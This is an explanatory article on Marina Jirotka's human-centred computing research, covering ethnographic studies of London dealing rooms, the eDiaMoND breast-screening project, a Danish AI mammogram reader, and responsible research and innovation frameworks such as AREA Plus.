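# Marina Jirotka's human-centred method for studying technology and responsibility

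## Jirotka's background and the study of a London dealing room

Marina Jirotka is Professor of Human Centred Computing at the University of Oxford. She studies how people use computer systems in their daily work, and how researchers and companies can take responsibility for the effects of the technology they build. Her method combines close observation of a setting with engagement, in which the people who will use a system or live with its effects help discuss and shape it. She and her colleagues developed the observational side of the method in financial dealing rooms in the early 1990s. They later extended it in a breast-screening project, a framework for responsible computing research, and work on robot accidents.

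Jirotka grew up in Scotland in a family of scientists. Her parents had come to Britain as refugees from Czechoslovakia before the Second World War. She studied social anthropology and psychology at Goldsmiths College in London. In the 1980s she took courses in computing and AI, where she touched a computer for the first time, as she recalls in the University of Oxford's profile *Marina Jirotka*. Her first work in AI concerned knowledge-based systems, programs that store an expert's knowledge explicitly and reason from it. She then moved to Oxford to research requirements engineering, the part of system design that establishes what a system must do, and for whom. She now describes knowledge as something people also produce together, "not just residing in the head". She completed her doctorate in 2001 and later advised a House of Lords committee on children and the internet. With the roboticist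 Alan Winfield, she developed the ethical black box, a recorder for investigating robot accidents.

### Studying work in order to design for it

Interest in observing work grew partly out of expensive failures. In the early 1990s the London Stock Exchange abandoned TAURUS, a system meant to replace paper-based trading, after spending an estimated £400 million. Heath, Knoblauch and Luff recount in *Technology and social interaction* (2000) that the project was nearly complete when it emerged that the system would not meet its users' needs. At the London Ambulance Service, a computer system for dispatching ambulances caused chaos until staff went back to paper. The official inquiry found that managers had been misguided or naive to believe that a computer system could change working practices by itself.

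Dealing-room software might be required to record the price and quantity of every deal. Engineers traditionally based such requirements on documented procedures and what users told them, but both can mislead. In *Integrating ethnography into the requirements engineering process*, Sommerville, Rodden and colleagues point out that teams divide their work in ways that job descriptions don't record, and renegotiate the division as circumstances change. Workers find this hard to describe, and may not admit to practices that break the organisation's rules.

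Another method is ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods in a setting and record what people there do and say. Anthropologists developed it to study other societies, and ethnographers typically arrive without a fixed list of questions. In a dealing room, an ethnographer would sit near the dealers through many trading days and note how they handle calls, paper and interruptions. Workplace studies examine in detail, often using video, how people use tools and coordinate with each other at work. A researcher can replay a few seconds of video showing a dealer's hands, telephone and neighbours to see who looked up, and at which word.

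Many of the people who did this research met in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), a field that studies how groups work together and how computer systems can support them. A dealing room is an obvious subject for CSCW because dealers have their own telephones and deals but depend on one another. One of the field's disappointments was COLAB, an early system for meetings that gave each participant a private computer linked to a shared screen. Its designers wanted contributions to be anonymous so that more people would take part and decisions would be less biased. Participants then struggled to tell who had written what, which made it hard to understand remarks that referred to earlier ones. In *Workplace Studies*, Luff, Hindmarsh and Heath (2000) attribute such troubles more to the designers' ideas of what a decision or a task is than to poor engineering.

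Much of their own view came from ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies the methods by which people make their actions understandable to one another. An ethnomethodologist in a dealing room would ask how a dealer at the next desk can tell that a deal has just closed. Lucy Suchman introduced computer scientists to this approach with *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which included a study of people using a photocopier. At the time, many AI researchers assumed that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out. Suchman argued that people use plans as a resource, relying on common sense to fit them to whatever comes up, and that plans do not determine what people do.

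Ethnomethodologists call an action accountable when others can see it and understand what it is. A dealer who puts down the telephone and reaches for a deal ticket is accountable in this sense to everyone nearby. In governance, accountability means having to answer for what happened. If a client disputes a price, the dealer must answer for it, and the firm will look at any tape of the call and at the ticket, which can serve both kinds of accountability.

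### Voice recognition for share dealers

In *Unpacking Collaboration* (1993), Heath, Jirotka, Paul Luff and Jon Hindmarsh examined share dealing at a securities house in the City of London, the capital's financial district. They looked at how dealers carry out particular tasks and interweave individual work with joint work.

The research was also relevant to a commercial plan by British Telecom (BT), which was developing voice recognition to help dealers record information more quickly. Dealers wrote the details of each deal by hand on a paper ticket, and other staff later typed them into a computer. According to Luff and colleagues, the new system would "capture" the contents of a deal as the dealer made it on the telephone.

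A patent that BT obtained several years later suggests how such a system could work, though it may have no direct connection with the proposal that Jirotka's group assessed. *Transaction support apparatus* (Reeder, Fisher and colleagues, 2000) links the dealer's telephone to a speech recogniser with a small vocabulary of numbers, currencies, types of security, and words such as "buy" and "sell". The recogniser compares incoming speech with stored models of how that dealer pronounces each word. When the match is close enough, the software enters the word in a record with fields for the dealer, client, time, commodity, volume and price. The dealer sees the record on a screen, with asterisks for missing entries, and has a short time, perhaps a minute, to correct it.

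Such a system works only if the dealer says everything the record needs into the telephone, in words the software can recognise. The researchers found that the developers had misjudged how much dealers did on the telephone and what they did there. Dealers also collaborated, both with the dealer at the other end of a call and with colleagues in the same room. According to the University of Oxford, observation allowed the group to identify where the technology might succeed and where it might fail. The findings suggest that software could probably fill in a ticket from a call in which one dealer states a complete deal to another, but would miss whatever dealers settled across the desks. It could also easily go wrong when two people reached the terms bit by bit, trying out prices and dropping them. The BT patent describes dealers who negotiate by gestures, signals and speech, in rooms that stop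 working reliably beyond about 14 to 18 people.

A second study shows why interviews are a poor substitute for video in studying a shared room. Heath and Luff filmed and observed control rooms on the London Underground, where controllers, information assistants and signal assistants each have separate duties. In an emergency nobody has time to brief the others. As Heath, Knoblauch and Luff explain, a controller who is rescheduling trains talks through the changes out loud, and staff who radio a driver pronounce certain words so that colleagues can overhear what matters to them. This is in nobody's job description, and a controller interviewed in an office would be unlikely to mention it and might not know that they did it. The Underground evidence shows that a designer who treats a telephone call as a private exchange between two people may stop colleagues from overhearing what they need,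 though it does not prove that share dealers relied on each other in the same way.

BT rethought its proposal. The researchers suggested alternatives, including digital-pen systems, which they thought would fit better with how dealers produced a deal together. A dealer using a digital pen would still write where others could watch, and the details would reach the computer without a second person typing them in.

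Luff, Hindmarsh and Heath, who report BT's change of mind, all took part in the research, and they describe no trial of the pen against the voice system. The case is therefore good evidence that observation can expose a faulty assumption while a company can still change course, but much weaker evidence that the alternative was better. The importance of the shared room has some independent support. Van Daalen, Chiasson and Devadoss (2008), in *Virtuality and non-virtuality in remote stock trading*, studied a European group of stock traders who had the technology to work apart but preferred to stay face to face, partly because they needed instant and effortless communication.

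### Turning observations into requirements

In her doctoral thesis, *An investigation into contextual approaches to requirements capture* (2001), Jirotka took up the problem of giving engineers a method, using dealing rooms as her main example. She began by analysing in detail how people produce their work from moment to moment and communicate as they do it. From this she drew what she called "sensitivities", things for a requirements analyst to look out for in any natural setting. She also tried to model the resources people use to coordinate, investigating formal notations that computer scientists had developed for sequential and communicating processes.

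The best-known notation of this type is Communicating Sequential Processes, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1978 and developed at Oxford. It represents each participant as a process, a sequence of events in a fixed order. A much simplified dealing room, which is an illustration and not Jirotka's own model, might look like this:

DEALER = agree → write → hand over → DEALER

CLERK = hand over → enter → CLERK

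The arrow means "and then", and the name at the end of each line means that the sequence starts again. Because "hand over" occurs in both lines, the dealer and the clerk have to do it together. The other events belong to one of them alone, so the clerk can type in one ticket while the dealer agrees the next deal. Now add a colleague who takes the sight of a dealer writing as a sign that a deal has closed, and then adjusts a price:

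NEIGHBOUR = write → adjust → NEIGHBOUR

If voice recognition replaced the ticket, the dealer would no longer write, so the model's "write" event would never occur and the neighbour would stay stuck at the first step. An engineer could see from the model, before anyone built the system, that the neighbour would need some other sign. Jirotka intended her models to be used in roughly this way. Designers could consider what conflicts a technology would introduce, and the models would give social scientists new questions to take back to the dealing room.

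The notation also misrepresents part of the example. Because "write" is now a shared event, the dealer in the model cannot write until the neighbour is ready to notice, but a real dealer writes whether or not anybody is looking. A modeller can fix this by adding events for noticing and failing to notice. Someone must still decide in advance which events count, though, and ethnomethodologists hold that people settle what an action means as the situation unfolds. Luff and colleagues warn that methods which formalise users' requirements may reproduce the rigid assumptions they were supposed to replace. Jirotka ended the thesis by discussing what would have to be in place before software developers could adopt her approach. She and Luff continued the modelling work in *Communicating Sequential Activities* (2004), whose title echoes Hoare's.

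### The objection that engineers cannot use ethnography

Critics of ethnography in system design say that it takes too long and leaves engineers with interesting stories but no specification. Heath, Knoblauch and Luff acknowledge a continuing debate over how the method could contribute to requirements engineering, and name Anderson and Sommerville among the contributors. The criticism is most persuasive when it comes from people who had tried the method and liked it, as Ian Sommerville's group of software engineers at Lancaster University had. The group worked with sociologists observing the London Air Traffic Control Centre and used the observations to design a new interface to the controllers' flight database.

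The controllers tracked aircraft with paper strips, one for each flight, which they arranged by hand in racks. The fieldwork suggested that it would be dangerous to have the computer sort the strips, as a software designer naturally would. A controller who places a strip by hand has to look at it and at the strips around it, and so notices early that two flights may come into conflict. Sommerville and colleagues therefore required that the system not place new strips in a default order or re-order the rack when a strip changed. They also decided against letting controllers customise the look of their strips, a feature that interface designers usually recommend, because supervisors walked around the room reading the racks at a glance, and even slight differences between displays would have slowed them down.

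These precise requirements came from observation, yet Sommerville and colleagues concluded that the ethnography "did not result in specific, detailed systems requirements" and had mainly given them background knowledge and pointers. Useful findings appeared unpredictably among many anecdotes. Engineers look for abstractions, while ethnographers are reluctant to abstract in case they lose an important detail. For some time, the two groups did not understand each other's terms. When the engineers said that a mathematical specification defined the "semantics" of some data, the sociologists replied that people negotiate meanings socially and that no mathematical system could capture them.

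*On the social organisation of organisations* (Jirotka, Gilbert and Luff, 1992) discussed the problems that researchers still had to overcome before studies of everyday work could inform design. Jirotka addressed these problems partly through the thesis, with its sensitivities and formal models, and partly by teaching the method to people who write requirements. She wrote *A Handbook for Video Based Requirements Elicitation* (1995) with Martin Aylett, and gave a *Tutorial on Video Supported Ethnography for Requirements Capture and Analysis* (1998) at an international requirements engineering conference.

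Film speeds up the research only a little. It reduces the time a researcher has to spend in the room, because the analyst can replay the same few minutes, but repeated viewing is also slow. Sommerville's group found a more practical remedy. Their ethnographer regularly returned from the site to report, and entered interim notes in a software tool that the engineers were using at the same time.

Whether ethnographic findings can be translated for engineers depends on what the engineers want from the research. The dealing-room study could be useful without yielding a specification, because BT's proposal rested on assumptions about dealers, some of which were wrong. Similarly, most of the air traffic requirements are instructions to leave something out, each with a reason that an engineer can check against the fieldwork. Engineers also may not closely follow the orderly process that ethnography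 supposedly fails to fit. Luff and colleagues cite a study by Graham Button and Wes Sharrock of software engineers who wrote the requirements after the design to get their work done.

The objection still stands if the aim is a general procedure that leads from fieldwork to a specification. Luff and colleagues accept that rich ethnographic description does not convert into design guidelines, and that attempts to convert it tend to gloss over the details that made it worth having. Later researchers tried other formats. In *Social analysis in the requirements engineering process*, Viller and Sommerville developed Coherence, a structured method for social analysis. In *Informing the Requirements Process with Patterns of Cooperative Interaction*, Sommerville, Martin and Rouncefield (2003) presented findings from many settings as reusable patterns. The Lancaster group was still looking for the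 right format a decade after the air traffic project, which suggests how hard the problem is.

### Voice capture after the dealing-room study

Speech recognition has improved since the 1990s. MarketVoice (2017) reported that Cloud9 Technologies, a New York firm, could accurately transcribe nearly 100% of voice trades, while earlier attempts had reached only the low 60s. Poor recordings from traditional dealing-room telephones had been one obstacle.

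Even an accurate transcript doesn't show which words amount to a deal. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes voice trading in *Use Case 7*. The trader brings a transcription service into the call and dictates the final terms after a key phrase such as "Confirm", which separates the deal from the negotiation before it. The software then fills in a ticket, and the trader corrects and submits it. BT's inventors had relied on something similar when they applied their recogniser to the conversation in which a dealer confirms a deal. In both designs the trader has to talk in a way that suits the software. Someone would have to watch traders at work to learn whether the extra phrase gets in the way of a negotiation, or how colleagues find out about a deal when nobody writes a ticket, because transcription accuracy measures neither.

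## Ethics in everyday clinical work: the breast-screening project

In the early 2000s Jirotka and her colleagues used close observation to study work in breast-screening units, where staff have duties to patients as well as to one another. The researchers were part of eDiaMoND, a British project to build a shared database of digitised mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). *Working IT out in e-Science* (Hartswood, Jirotka and colleagues, 2005) describes a two-year pilot with a £4.1 million budget and a team of university and industrial partners at 12 sites. Four National Health Service (NHS) screening units tried out the database.

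At that time, the NHS invited women aged 50 to 64 for screening every three years. Staff X-rayed each breast on film, and trained readers examined the films for signs of abnormality. If they saw something suspicious, the unit called the woman back for further tests. The designers of eDiaMoND planned to link the units through a grid, a network that lets separate institutions pool their data and computing power. Radiologists could then train on a large collection of cases, and researchers could use it to study the disease or develop image-analysis software. A unit with too few readers might also send its mammograms to readers elsewhere, an arrangement called distributed screening.

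To find out what such a system had to do, the team drew on earlier ethnographic studies of screening and did new fieldwork in several units, taking notes and filming staff at routine work. Users attended workshops, and clinicians joined design meetings, where they gave their views of the project's aims and explained how screening worked. Once the developers had built prototype workstations, clinicians tried them, in their own units where possible. The team particularly wanted to know what would change when a mammogram became a digital file, because readers might depend on film in ways that nobody had written down, as the share dealers had depended on paper tickets.

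### Trust between readers

Jirotka, Procter and colleagues (2005), in *Collaboration and Trust in Healthcare Innovation*, found that trust among clinicians depended on being able to see and make sense of one another's work, which ethnomethodologists call accountability. Earlier fieldwork by Mark Hartswood, Rob Procter and colleagues helps to explain why. They reported in *Performance management in breast screening* (2002) that readers develop shared practices, such as annotating films, that help to keep their performance within acceptable levels. Someone who works beside a colleague for years sees those annotations every day and can learn, for example, that the colleague is cautious about a certain kind of shadow.

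The finding cast doubt on distributed screening, in which a unit short of readers would send its images over the grid to a unit with time to spare. The opinion that came back would be a stranger's, and the unit receiving it would have no experience of that reader by which to judge it. A fast connection would therefore not have been enough. Reading at a distance might still work if designers let readers in different units see each other's annotations, or if the units arranged for their readers to meet.

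Familiarity is not always a good reason for trust, however, since a reader may go on trusting an old colleague whose performance has declined. Jensen and Bjerring (2026) explain in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* that the Danish screening programme has two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing what the other decided, because seeing a colleague's verdict can sway one's own. A designer would therefore want readers to know how their colleagues generally work, but not what a colleague has just concluded about the same image. Some trust is still unavoidable because, as *Implicit trust in clinical decision-making by multidisciplinary teams* (2019) points out, no member of a clinical team has full access to all the evidence.

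Jirotka and her co-authors also observed what they called practical ethical action, the things people do in their everyday work to act rightly. Much of it concerned the handling of sensitive data. In one example from the same project, auditors and researchers want complete, consistent records, but staff enter the data while looking after patients. According to Hartswood and colleagues, front-line staff "inevitably and justifiably" put care first, and auditors later combine several sources to fill the gaps. Staff don't need to consult an ethical code to make this choice. A designer who made every field compulsory to improve the research data would interfere with it without noticing.

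Records that staff make in this way can be hard for outsiders to use. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, recall a study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s by the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner. Most of the clinic's files lacked information that a statistician would have wanted. Staff had no trouble understanding them because they knew the patients, the colleagues who had written the notes and how the clinic ran. People who read such files in a national database lack this knowledge.

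### Eighteen months for ethics approval

The project also had to meet formal research ethics requirements, which took about 18 months of its two years. The team needed clearance from both a multi-site committee and local ones, and had to comply with the Data Protection Act. It could ask women's consent to use new cases, but it also wanted to use archives that the units had compiled for training, and it could not realistically contact the women in them for consent. The NHS was made up of more than 400 legal entities, each of which could appoint its own guardian of patient data. Researchers who might see a patient's name, including ethnographers who only wanted to watch the staff, needed honorary contracts with the particular hospital or clinic.

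The team could not begin to acquire and process patient data until the approvals were complete, which left roughly six months for this work. The approvals allowed the project to keep anonymised data for up to ten years. Anonymising the data protected women's privacy, but it also meant that the team could no longer find a woman's record and delete it if she wanted to withdraw.

Meanwhile, the technical and clinical partners' interests were diverging. Grid technology was unfinished and had few ready-made components, and the NHS generally did not allow connections between its networks and those of universities. The technical partners responded by concentrating on fewer problems, which the clinicians found less and less relevant. Hartswood and colleagues attribute part of the disappointment to how such projects win funding. Applicants emphasise benefits to patients, so clinicians come to expect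 a working system when the project is likely to produce only a demonstration.

The worst dispute was over the format of the data. The partners building the data-collection tools wanted a complete specification before they started, but the clinicians could not agree on a core set of data, so the work stalled. When staff finally used the tools, they quickly found that some fields and codes were missing and others were wrong for their purpose. By then the databases, collection tools and screening applications all depended on the same format, so changing it in one place would have meant changing it everywhere. Clinicians complained that the data did not reflect their practice or their terms. The developers replied that the requests came too late and that the clinicians had wasted earlier opportunities to say what they needed. The partners avoided the problem by treating eDiaMoND as a prototype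 and leaving data quality to later projects.

### Requirements that appear only in use

Hartswood and colleagues thought that both sides had misunderstood the problem. They argued that more workshops would not have produced the missing fields, because people discover some requirements only when they try to get a job done with the system. In ordinary work, people don't notice most of their tools and methods until a task runs into difficulty, and only then can they say what would help. A radiologist in a workshop has to imagine which details a training case should contain, which eDiaMoND's users found hard. With a trainee beside her and a form on the screen, she would see at once that the code she wanted was missing.

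If that is right, a project that completes its requirements before anyone uses the system will always miss some of them. Users often adapt a system after it arrives, but how well they manage depends on luck. Hartswood and his co-authors proposed co-realisation as a remedy. It is a form of co-design, in which the people who will use or be affected by a system help to shape it. In co-realisation, developers work in the users' workplace over a long period, so that design continues while the system is in use. In eDiaMoND, a developer at a screening unit could have watched a radiologist look for the missing code, added it that afternoon and seen the next day whether it helped.

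Sending developers to live with their users is expensive, and Hartswood and colleagues give no estimate of the cost. With four pilot units, the project would have needed either four sets of developers or one set who travelled, and each developer would have needed an honorary contract. Developers at each unit would also have adapted the form to local practice, so the four forms would have diverged, but the shared database was useful only if they matched. Someone would still have had to negotiate a common format. The long wait for ethics approval would have hurt co-realisation especially badly, because co-realisation depends on real use and the team had no patient data for three-quarters of the project.

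The project also did not test the method. The claim that co-realisation would bring "substantial gains" is based on problems that arose without it, and a simpler change might have prevented some of them. If the developers had let users add fields to the database, staff could have corrected many omissions themselves. Hartswood and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of flexibility was one of the project's lessons. eDiaMoND is therefore weak evidence about which way of working best handles requirements that emerge late, though it is good evidence that some do.

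### From what clinicians do to what they ought to do

In the dealing room, fieldwork showed whether a product suited the people who would use it. Practical ethical action raises a harder problem, because the researchers described what clinicians did as ethical and asked designers to support it. An old objection in philosophy, usually credited to David Hume, is that no description of how things are can establish by itself how they ought to be. Applied to studies of work, it runs as follows:

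1. Fieldwork shows what professionals do and what they accept from one another.
2. A whole profession can accept something that is wrong.
3. So the fact that professionals accept a practice does not show that the practice is right.
4. Designers who want to protect ethical practice need to know which practices are right.
5. Fieldwork alone therefore cannot tell designers which practices to protect.

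Medical history readily supports the second step. Well into the twentieth century, many doctors kept a diagnosis of cancer from the patient, and their colleagues saw this as kind. An ethnographer on such a ward would have often recorded staff tactfully concealing the truth, and could have accurately described this as how they tried to act rightly.

Jirotka and colleagues concluded that future systems must be "compatible with the ways in which trust is achieved" in clinical work. If this is practical advice, meaning that clinicians will not use a system that disrupts the basis of their trust, the objection does little to weaken it. As a moral claim, it needs another premise, for instance that patients are safer when readers can judge each other's work. The claim that staff "justifiably" put care before paperwork also needs another premise, a principle about what clinicians owe to patients.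 The fieldwork shows how that principle applies to a form on a screen.

A defender of the method could reply that fieldworkers also observe moral standards, since clinicians criticise colleagues, make excuses and disagree about what a patient is owed. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ethnographers see only behaviour, but the difficulty remains because the standards a group uses to criticise its members may themselves be mistaken. *The expert eye*, a study based on 12 weeks of fieldwork in a breast radiology department, found that radiologists had a strong sense of ethical obligation, which the structure and moral expectations of the screening programme had helped to shape. If the programme leads to too many tests, a conscientious radiologist may feel obliged to order them.

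### An AI reader in Danish breast screening

Jensen and Bjerring examine a case in which published ethics and clinical practice seem to conflict. Denmark invites women aged 50 to 69 for screening. Traditionally, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if they disagree, the case goes to a conference for a third reading. The Capital Region, which was short of radiologists, began to use an AI system as the first reader. The software gives each mammogram a risk score from 0 to 100 (0–42 is low, 43–74 medium, and 75 or more high) and replaces the first radiologist when the score is low.

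Many writers on the ethics of medical AI would reject this. Jensen and Bjerring condense the literature into three conditions: AI should respect the autonomy of patients and doctors, clinicians should be able to monitor and challenge its outputs, and it should never have final authority or the same standing as a clinician. There are good reasons for these conditions. Software makes mistakes, and people may trust it too much. It also takes away practice that junior doctors need. Patients may feel that nobody is treating them as a person. Someone also has to be accountable when something goes wrong.

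The arguments for autonomous AI are the shortage of radiologists, who often read mammograms in their spare time, and the fear women feel while they wait for a result. Jensen and Bjerring think this fear may be decisive, since the whole Danish health service is under strain but has not given AI comparable authority elsewhere. Screening takes about five minutes and includes no consultation, so the software does not replace a conversation with a doctor. They contrast screening with the prevention of sudden cardiac death, where patients want a physician to take responsibility for difficult decisions, and conclude that a ban on autonomous AI cannot be a universal rule in medicine.

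Their evidence that the AI reader is accepted in practice comes from policy documents, press reports and its routine use in hospitals. They did not interview or observe clinicians, so the evidence shows that health authorities accept the system but not what radiologists think of it. Even widespread approval among radiologists would be open to Hume's objection. The stronger part of the argument rests on two reasons that anyone can assess: shorter waits spare women distress, and the software shortens waits without missing cancers. The first is a moral premise, and the second has to be tested in clinical trials.

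The software may also have less authority than Jensen and Bjerring suggest. They describe its assessment as a vote equal to a radiologist's, which no radiologist can overrule alone. But if it replaces the first reader only when the score is low, its vote in those cases is always that the mammogram looks normal. A radiologist still reads every image and can send any of them to the conference. The software's score determines only whether one radiologist or two read the mammogram.

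The anthropologist Perle Møhl (2026) studied what this is like for the remaining radiologist in *At se kræft* ("Seeing cancer"), based on five months of observation in a Danish screening unit, beginning about six months after it introduced an AI system in November 2021. She sat with radiologists as they read images, asked about particular judgements and followed the training of new readers. In Jensen and Bjerring's account, the human reader cannot tell whether the other reader is a person or a machine. The radiologists Møhl observed, however, could see the software's coloured marks on their screens, and they knew that no other person would read the images it had rated as probably normal. The two studies may describe different units, but the contrast shows how much a written description of a workflow can leave out.

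Some radiologists skipped the screen where the marks were clearest. Others spent extra time working out why the software had marked something, and began to doubt their own readings as well. Several found it new and uncomfortable to be alone with the responsibility. Radiologists who are unsure normally go back to the image with a colleague, point to the difficult area and reach a shared judgement, but they could not discuss a score with the software.

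Møhl also noticed an easily overlooked effect on training. Trainees may read a mammogram only when there is a second reader, so they no longer see the normal ones, which now go to a single radiologist. Radiologists learn to recognise abnormalities by first seeing thousands of normal breasts. The unit had adopted AI partly because it lacked specialists, but using it made training new ones harder.

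Møhl's study covers one unit and an early version of the system, which analysed each image separately and had no access to a woman's earlier mammograms. Later software may overcome those limits. Møhl says that changes in expertise take longer to appear than one period of fieldwork, and she does not oppose the use of AI in screening. Her observations suggest that it is too simple to say clinical practice accepts AI, because the radiologists who used the system every day also worried about what it did to their responsibility.

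Procter and colleagues offer an explanation for that worry, based on about 20 years of fieldwork in healthcare. They distinguish a formal account, such as written minutes, which is much the same whoever reads it, from a situated account, which a speaker fits to the listener and rephrases if the listener looks puzzled. A colleague at the screen gives a situated account, while a risk score is much closer to a formal one. In an earlier trial of software that prompted readers to look at parts of a mammogram, a prompt did not count as a finding until a reader had examined the image and used professional judgement to interpret it. Procter and his colleagues conclude that an AI's explanation has to satisfy the person at the screen and also help clinicians justify their decisions to colleagues and to the hospital. Some of their evidence is old, and they assume that the basic ways clinicians answer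 to each other have not changed. Møhl's more recent observations support this assumption.

If software could discuss an image in ordinary language, its assessments might be more accountable in the ethnomethodological sense, because a radiologist could question them. Accountability in governance is a separate matter. When Danish doctors tried IBM's Watson Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, they found some of its advice potentially dangerous, and the trial soon ended. Jensen and Bjerring remark that nobody asked the software to justify itself, whereas a doctor who had made the same errors would almost certainly have had to. If only one radiologist reads a mammogram and she misses a cancer, she will be asked to explain the error, although she did not decide that one reader was enough.

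## Asking researchers and the public: responsible innovation in computing

An ethnographer can observe people working in an existing screening unit, but a technology that is still being invented has no users to observe. Nobody can reliably predict its social consequences at that stage, and once they are visible, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. From 2011 Jirotka and her colleagues therefore relied more on asking people than on watching them. They interviewed computing researchers about what they felt responsible for, and later asked groups of students and professionals to judge a set of algorithms.

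The interviews were part of a project on responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach to governing research under which researchers should consider the purposes and effects of their work together with the people affected. Eden, Jirotka and Stahl, in *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), trace RRI to nanotechnology policy, beginning with a US law of 2003 and a European Commission strategy of 2004. Policymakers and researchers later applied it to geoengineering, synthetic biology and computing. Part of the motive was commercial, since the Commission feared that unforeseen public concerns could stop people from taking up new technology. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, in *Responsible research and innovation: From science in society to science for society, with society* (2012), instead argued for democratic control over the purposes of research and for letting public deliberation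 change its direction.

Their work shaped the version adopted by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds much of Britain's computing research. EPSRC's version consists of four activities, abbreviated as AREA. Researchers anticipate by describing the effects their work might have, intended or not, without trying to predict which will occur. They reflect on their motives, their assumptions and what they do not know. They engage by opening these matters to wider debate, and they act by letting the results influence the research. EPSRC recommends that all researchers show commitment to these principles, but in its guidance, updated in January 2026, it lets them choose the method and accepts that detailed consideration is sometimes premature or unwarranted.

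### What computing researchers said

Eden, Jirotka and Stahl's team, from Oxford and De Montfort University, interviewed 67 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Forty-eight were academics in computer science and related fields, from doctoral students to professors, and 11 worked for funding bodies. The others came from companies (three), professional organisations (three) and charities or similar groups (two). The team chose breadth over depth, covering as many areas of computing as it could. Interviews suited a study of opinions, but they couldn't show how researchers deal with ethical problems as they arise in the laboratory.

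Most of the researchers thought they were already responsible, by which they meant that they made their experiments repeatable, kept their laboratories safe, protected data and obtained consent. Few had thought about how their results might affect society. One roboticist, whose group had built a robot that could throw a ball six metres when earlier versions could throw it only one, said, "How you use that performance is not our part I think."

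Many researchers defended this view by saying that their work was fundamental and that its consequences were a matter for those who design applications. Eden and colleagues found this distinction weak. Most of the computer scientists described their projects as a mixture of fundamental and applied work, and even the most abstract research gets funding partly because it may benefit society. Application designers also receive a technology only after others have made the critical decisions about it.

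Researchers also had to describe the benefits of their work in grant applications but not the possible harms, and some feared that mentioning harms would lose them the grant. Many resisted the interviewers' questions at first, though by the end some acknowledged that nobody had ever asked them such things. Some said they worried about helping to create a surveillance society or putting people out of work, and roboticists described a debate over whether patients should be able to switch off a robot that assists them.

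Researchers and funders generally distrusted the idea of giving the public a say in funding decisions. One funder thought it ridiculous to expect members of the public to assess proposals that the funder could barely understand, but saw a possible role for them in high-level strategy.

### AREA Plus and the care robot

Jirotka and her co-authors returned to the interviews in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017). The article refers to five concerns about applying RRI to computing but describes only four. To address them, the team had extended AREA with four headings, which were product, process, people and purpose. The resulting grid, AREA Plus, has sixteen boxes, one for each combination of activity and heading. Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues had already presented the grid to computing professionals in *Responsible Innovation* (2014). The table below pairs each concern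 with its heading and one of the questions from the grid.

| Concern | Why it arises in computing | Heading | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable uses | Companies and users adapt a technology in ways its inventors did not foresee | Product | "What might be the potential use?" |
| Speed | A developer can release software that spreads widely the same day | Process | "How can your research structure become flexible?" |
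| Many hands | So many people contribute that it is hard to say who is accountable for the outcome | People | "Who is affected?" |
| Blurred boundaries | Systems merge, so it is hard to say what any one of them is for | Purpose | "Why should this research be undertaken?" |

The 2014 article opens with a software engineer who is helping to build an emotionally aware robot so that older people can live at home for longer. The robot is bulky and its owner is frail. Relatives and professional carers can direct some of the robot's actions over a network. The engineer knows how to make a machine safe, but is uneasy about the owner's independence and about a society that leaves the care of older people to machines. The article doesn't apply the grid to this example, but the engineer's team might do so as follows.

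The team anticipates by listing ways people might use the remote control. A daughter could steer the robot to find her father's glasses, or check every hour whether he is out of bed. The team members reflect by asking what they don't know, such as whether relatives will visit less often once the robot is there. They engage with older people, families and paid carers, and learn that the father wants to refuse remote visits while the daughter wants to look in if he has fallen. Finally, they act by changing the robot so that it shows when someone else is controlling it and asks the father's permission first, except in an emergency. They can do this only if they have left time and money for changes, which is why the grid includes a question about flexibility.

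The questions reveal the conflict between father and daughter but do not settle it. Someone still has to decide what counts as an emergency, and whether the father may switch the robot off altogether. A team that answers the grid's question "Who matters?" with "the customer" may side with whoever pays for the robot. A team could also fill in all sixteen boxes and then build what it had already planned. ORBIT, a service that trains researchers in RRI, warns in its guide *The EPSRC AREA framework, explained for researchers* that unless the research changes, the other three activities become "an audit trail rather than a working method".

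### Why the framework does not define responsibility

A definition of responsible research might have prevented some of these evasions, but Jirotka and her co-authors refused to give one. They describe RRI as a "contextual process" in which researchers become sensitive to relevant issues, and researchers and others become willing to respond to one another's needs. People in a democracy disagree about which technologies are desirable, and their interests compete. The right answer also varies with the setting. An off switch protects the father's independence while the robot is tidying his kitchen, but using it while the robot is lifting him out of the bath could injure him.

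This approach resembles Jirotka's thesis, which gave requirements analysts "sensitivities" instead of a checklist. The approach makes a persuasive case against a detailed universal code but a less persuasive one against any common standard, because people who disagree about the best option may still agree that some options are unacceptable. Without a minimum standard, it is hard to show that a research team that has held the discussions has behaved irresponsibly.

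### Choosing a fair algorithm

Webb, Patel and colleagues (2019), including Jirotka, later put the question of what is fair to a wider group. *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm* reports their exercise, which was part of UnBias, a project on fairness in algorithms. The researchers wanted to know how people with different technical knowledge would judge an algorithm if they could see what it did.

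The researchers used a real case in which a university had to allocate 34 coursework topics to 34 students, one each. The students had rated every topic from 1 (very unhappy to receive it) to 7 (very happy), with 4 meaning indifferent. The team ran five algorithms on these ratings. Total happiness is the sum of the students' ratings of the topics they received. To calculate total distance, a measure of inequality, the researchers added up the differences between each student's rating and everyone else's, then summed these totals.

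| Algorithm | What it does | Total happiness | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Minimises distance, but keeps at least 70% of the highest possible total happiness | 168 | 252 |
| A2 | Makes the least happy student as happy as possible, with the same 70% guarantee | 185 | 1,454 |
| A3 | Maximises total happiness | 213 | 994 |
| A4 | Makes the least happy student as happy as possible | 178 | 1,452 |
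| A5 | Minimises distance | 136 | 132 |

A5's only aim is equality, and its totals imply that 32 students received topics they felt indifferent about, one was slightly unhappy and one was slightly happy. A1's totals imply that 30 students were slightly happy, three were indifferent and one was happy.

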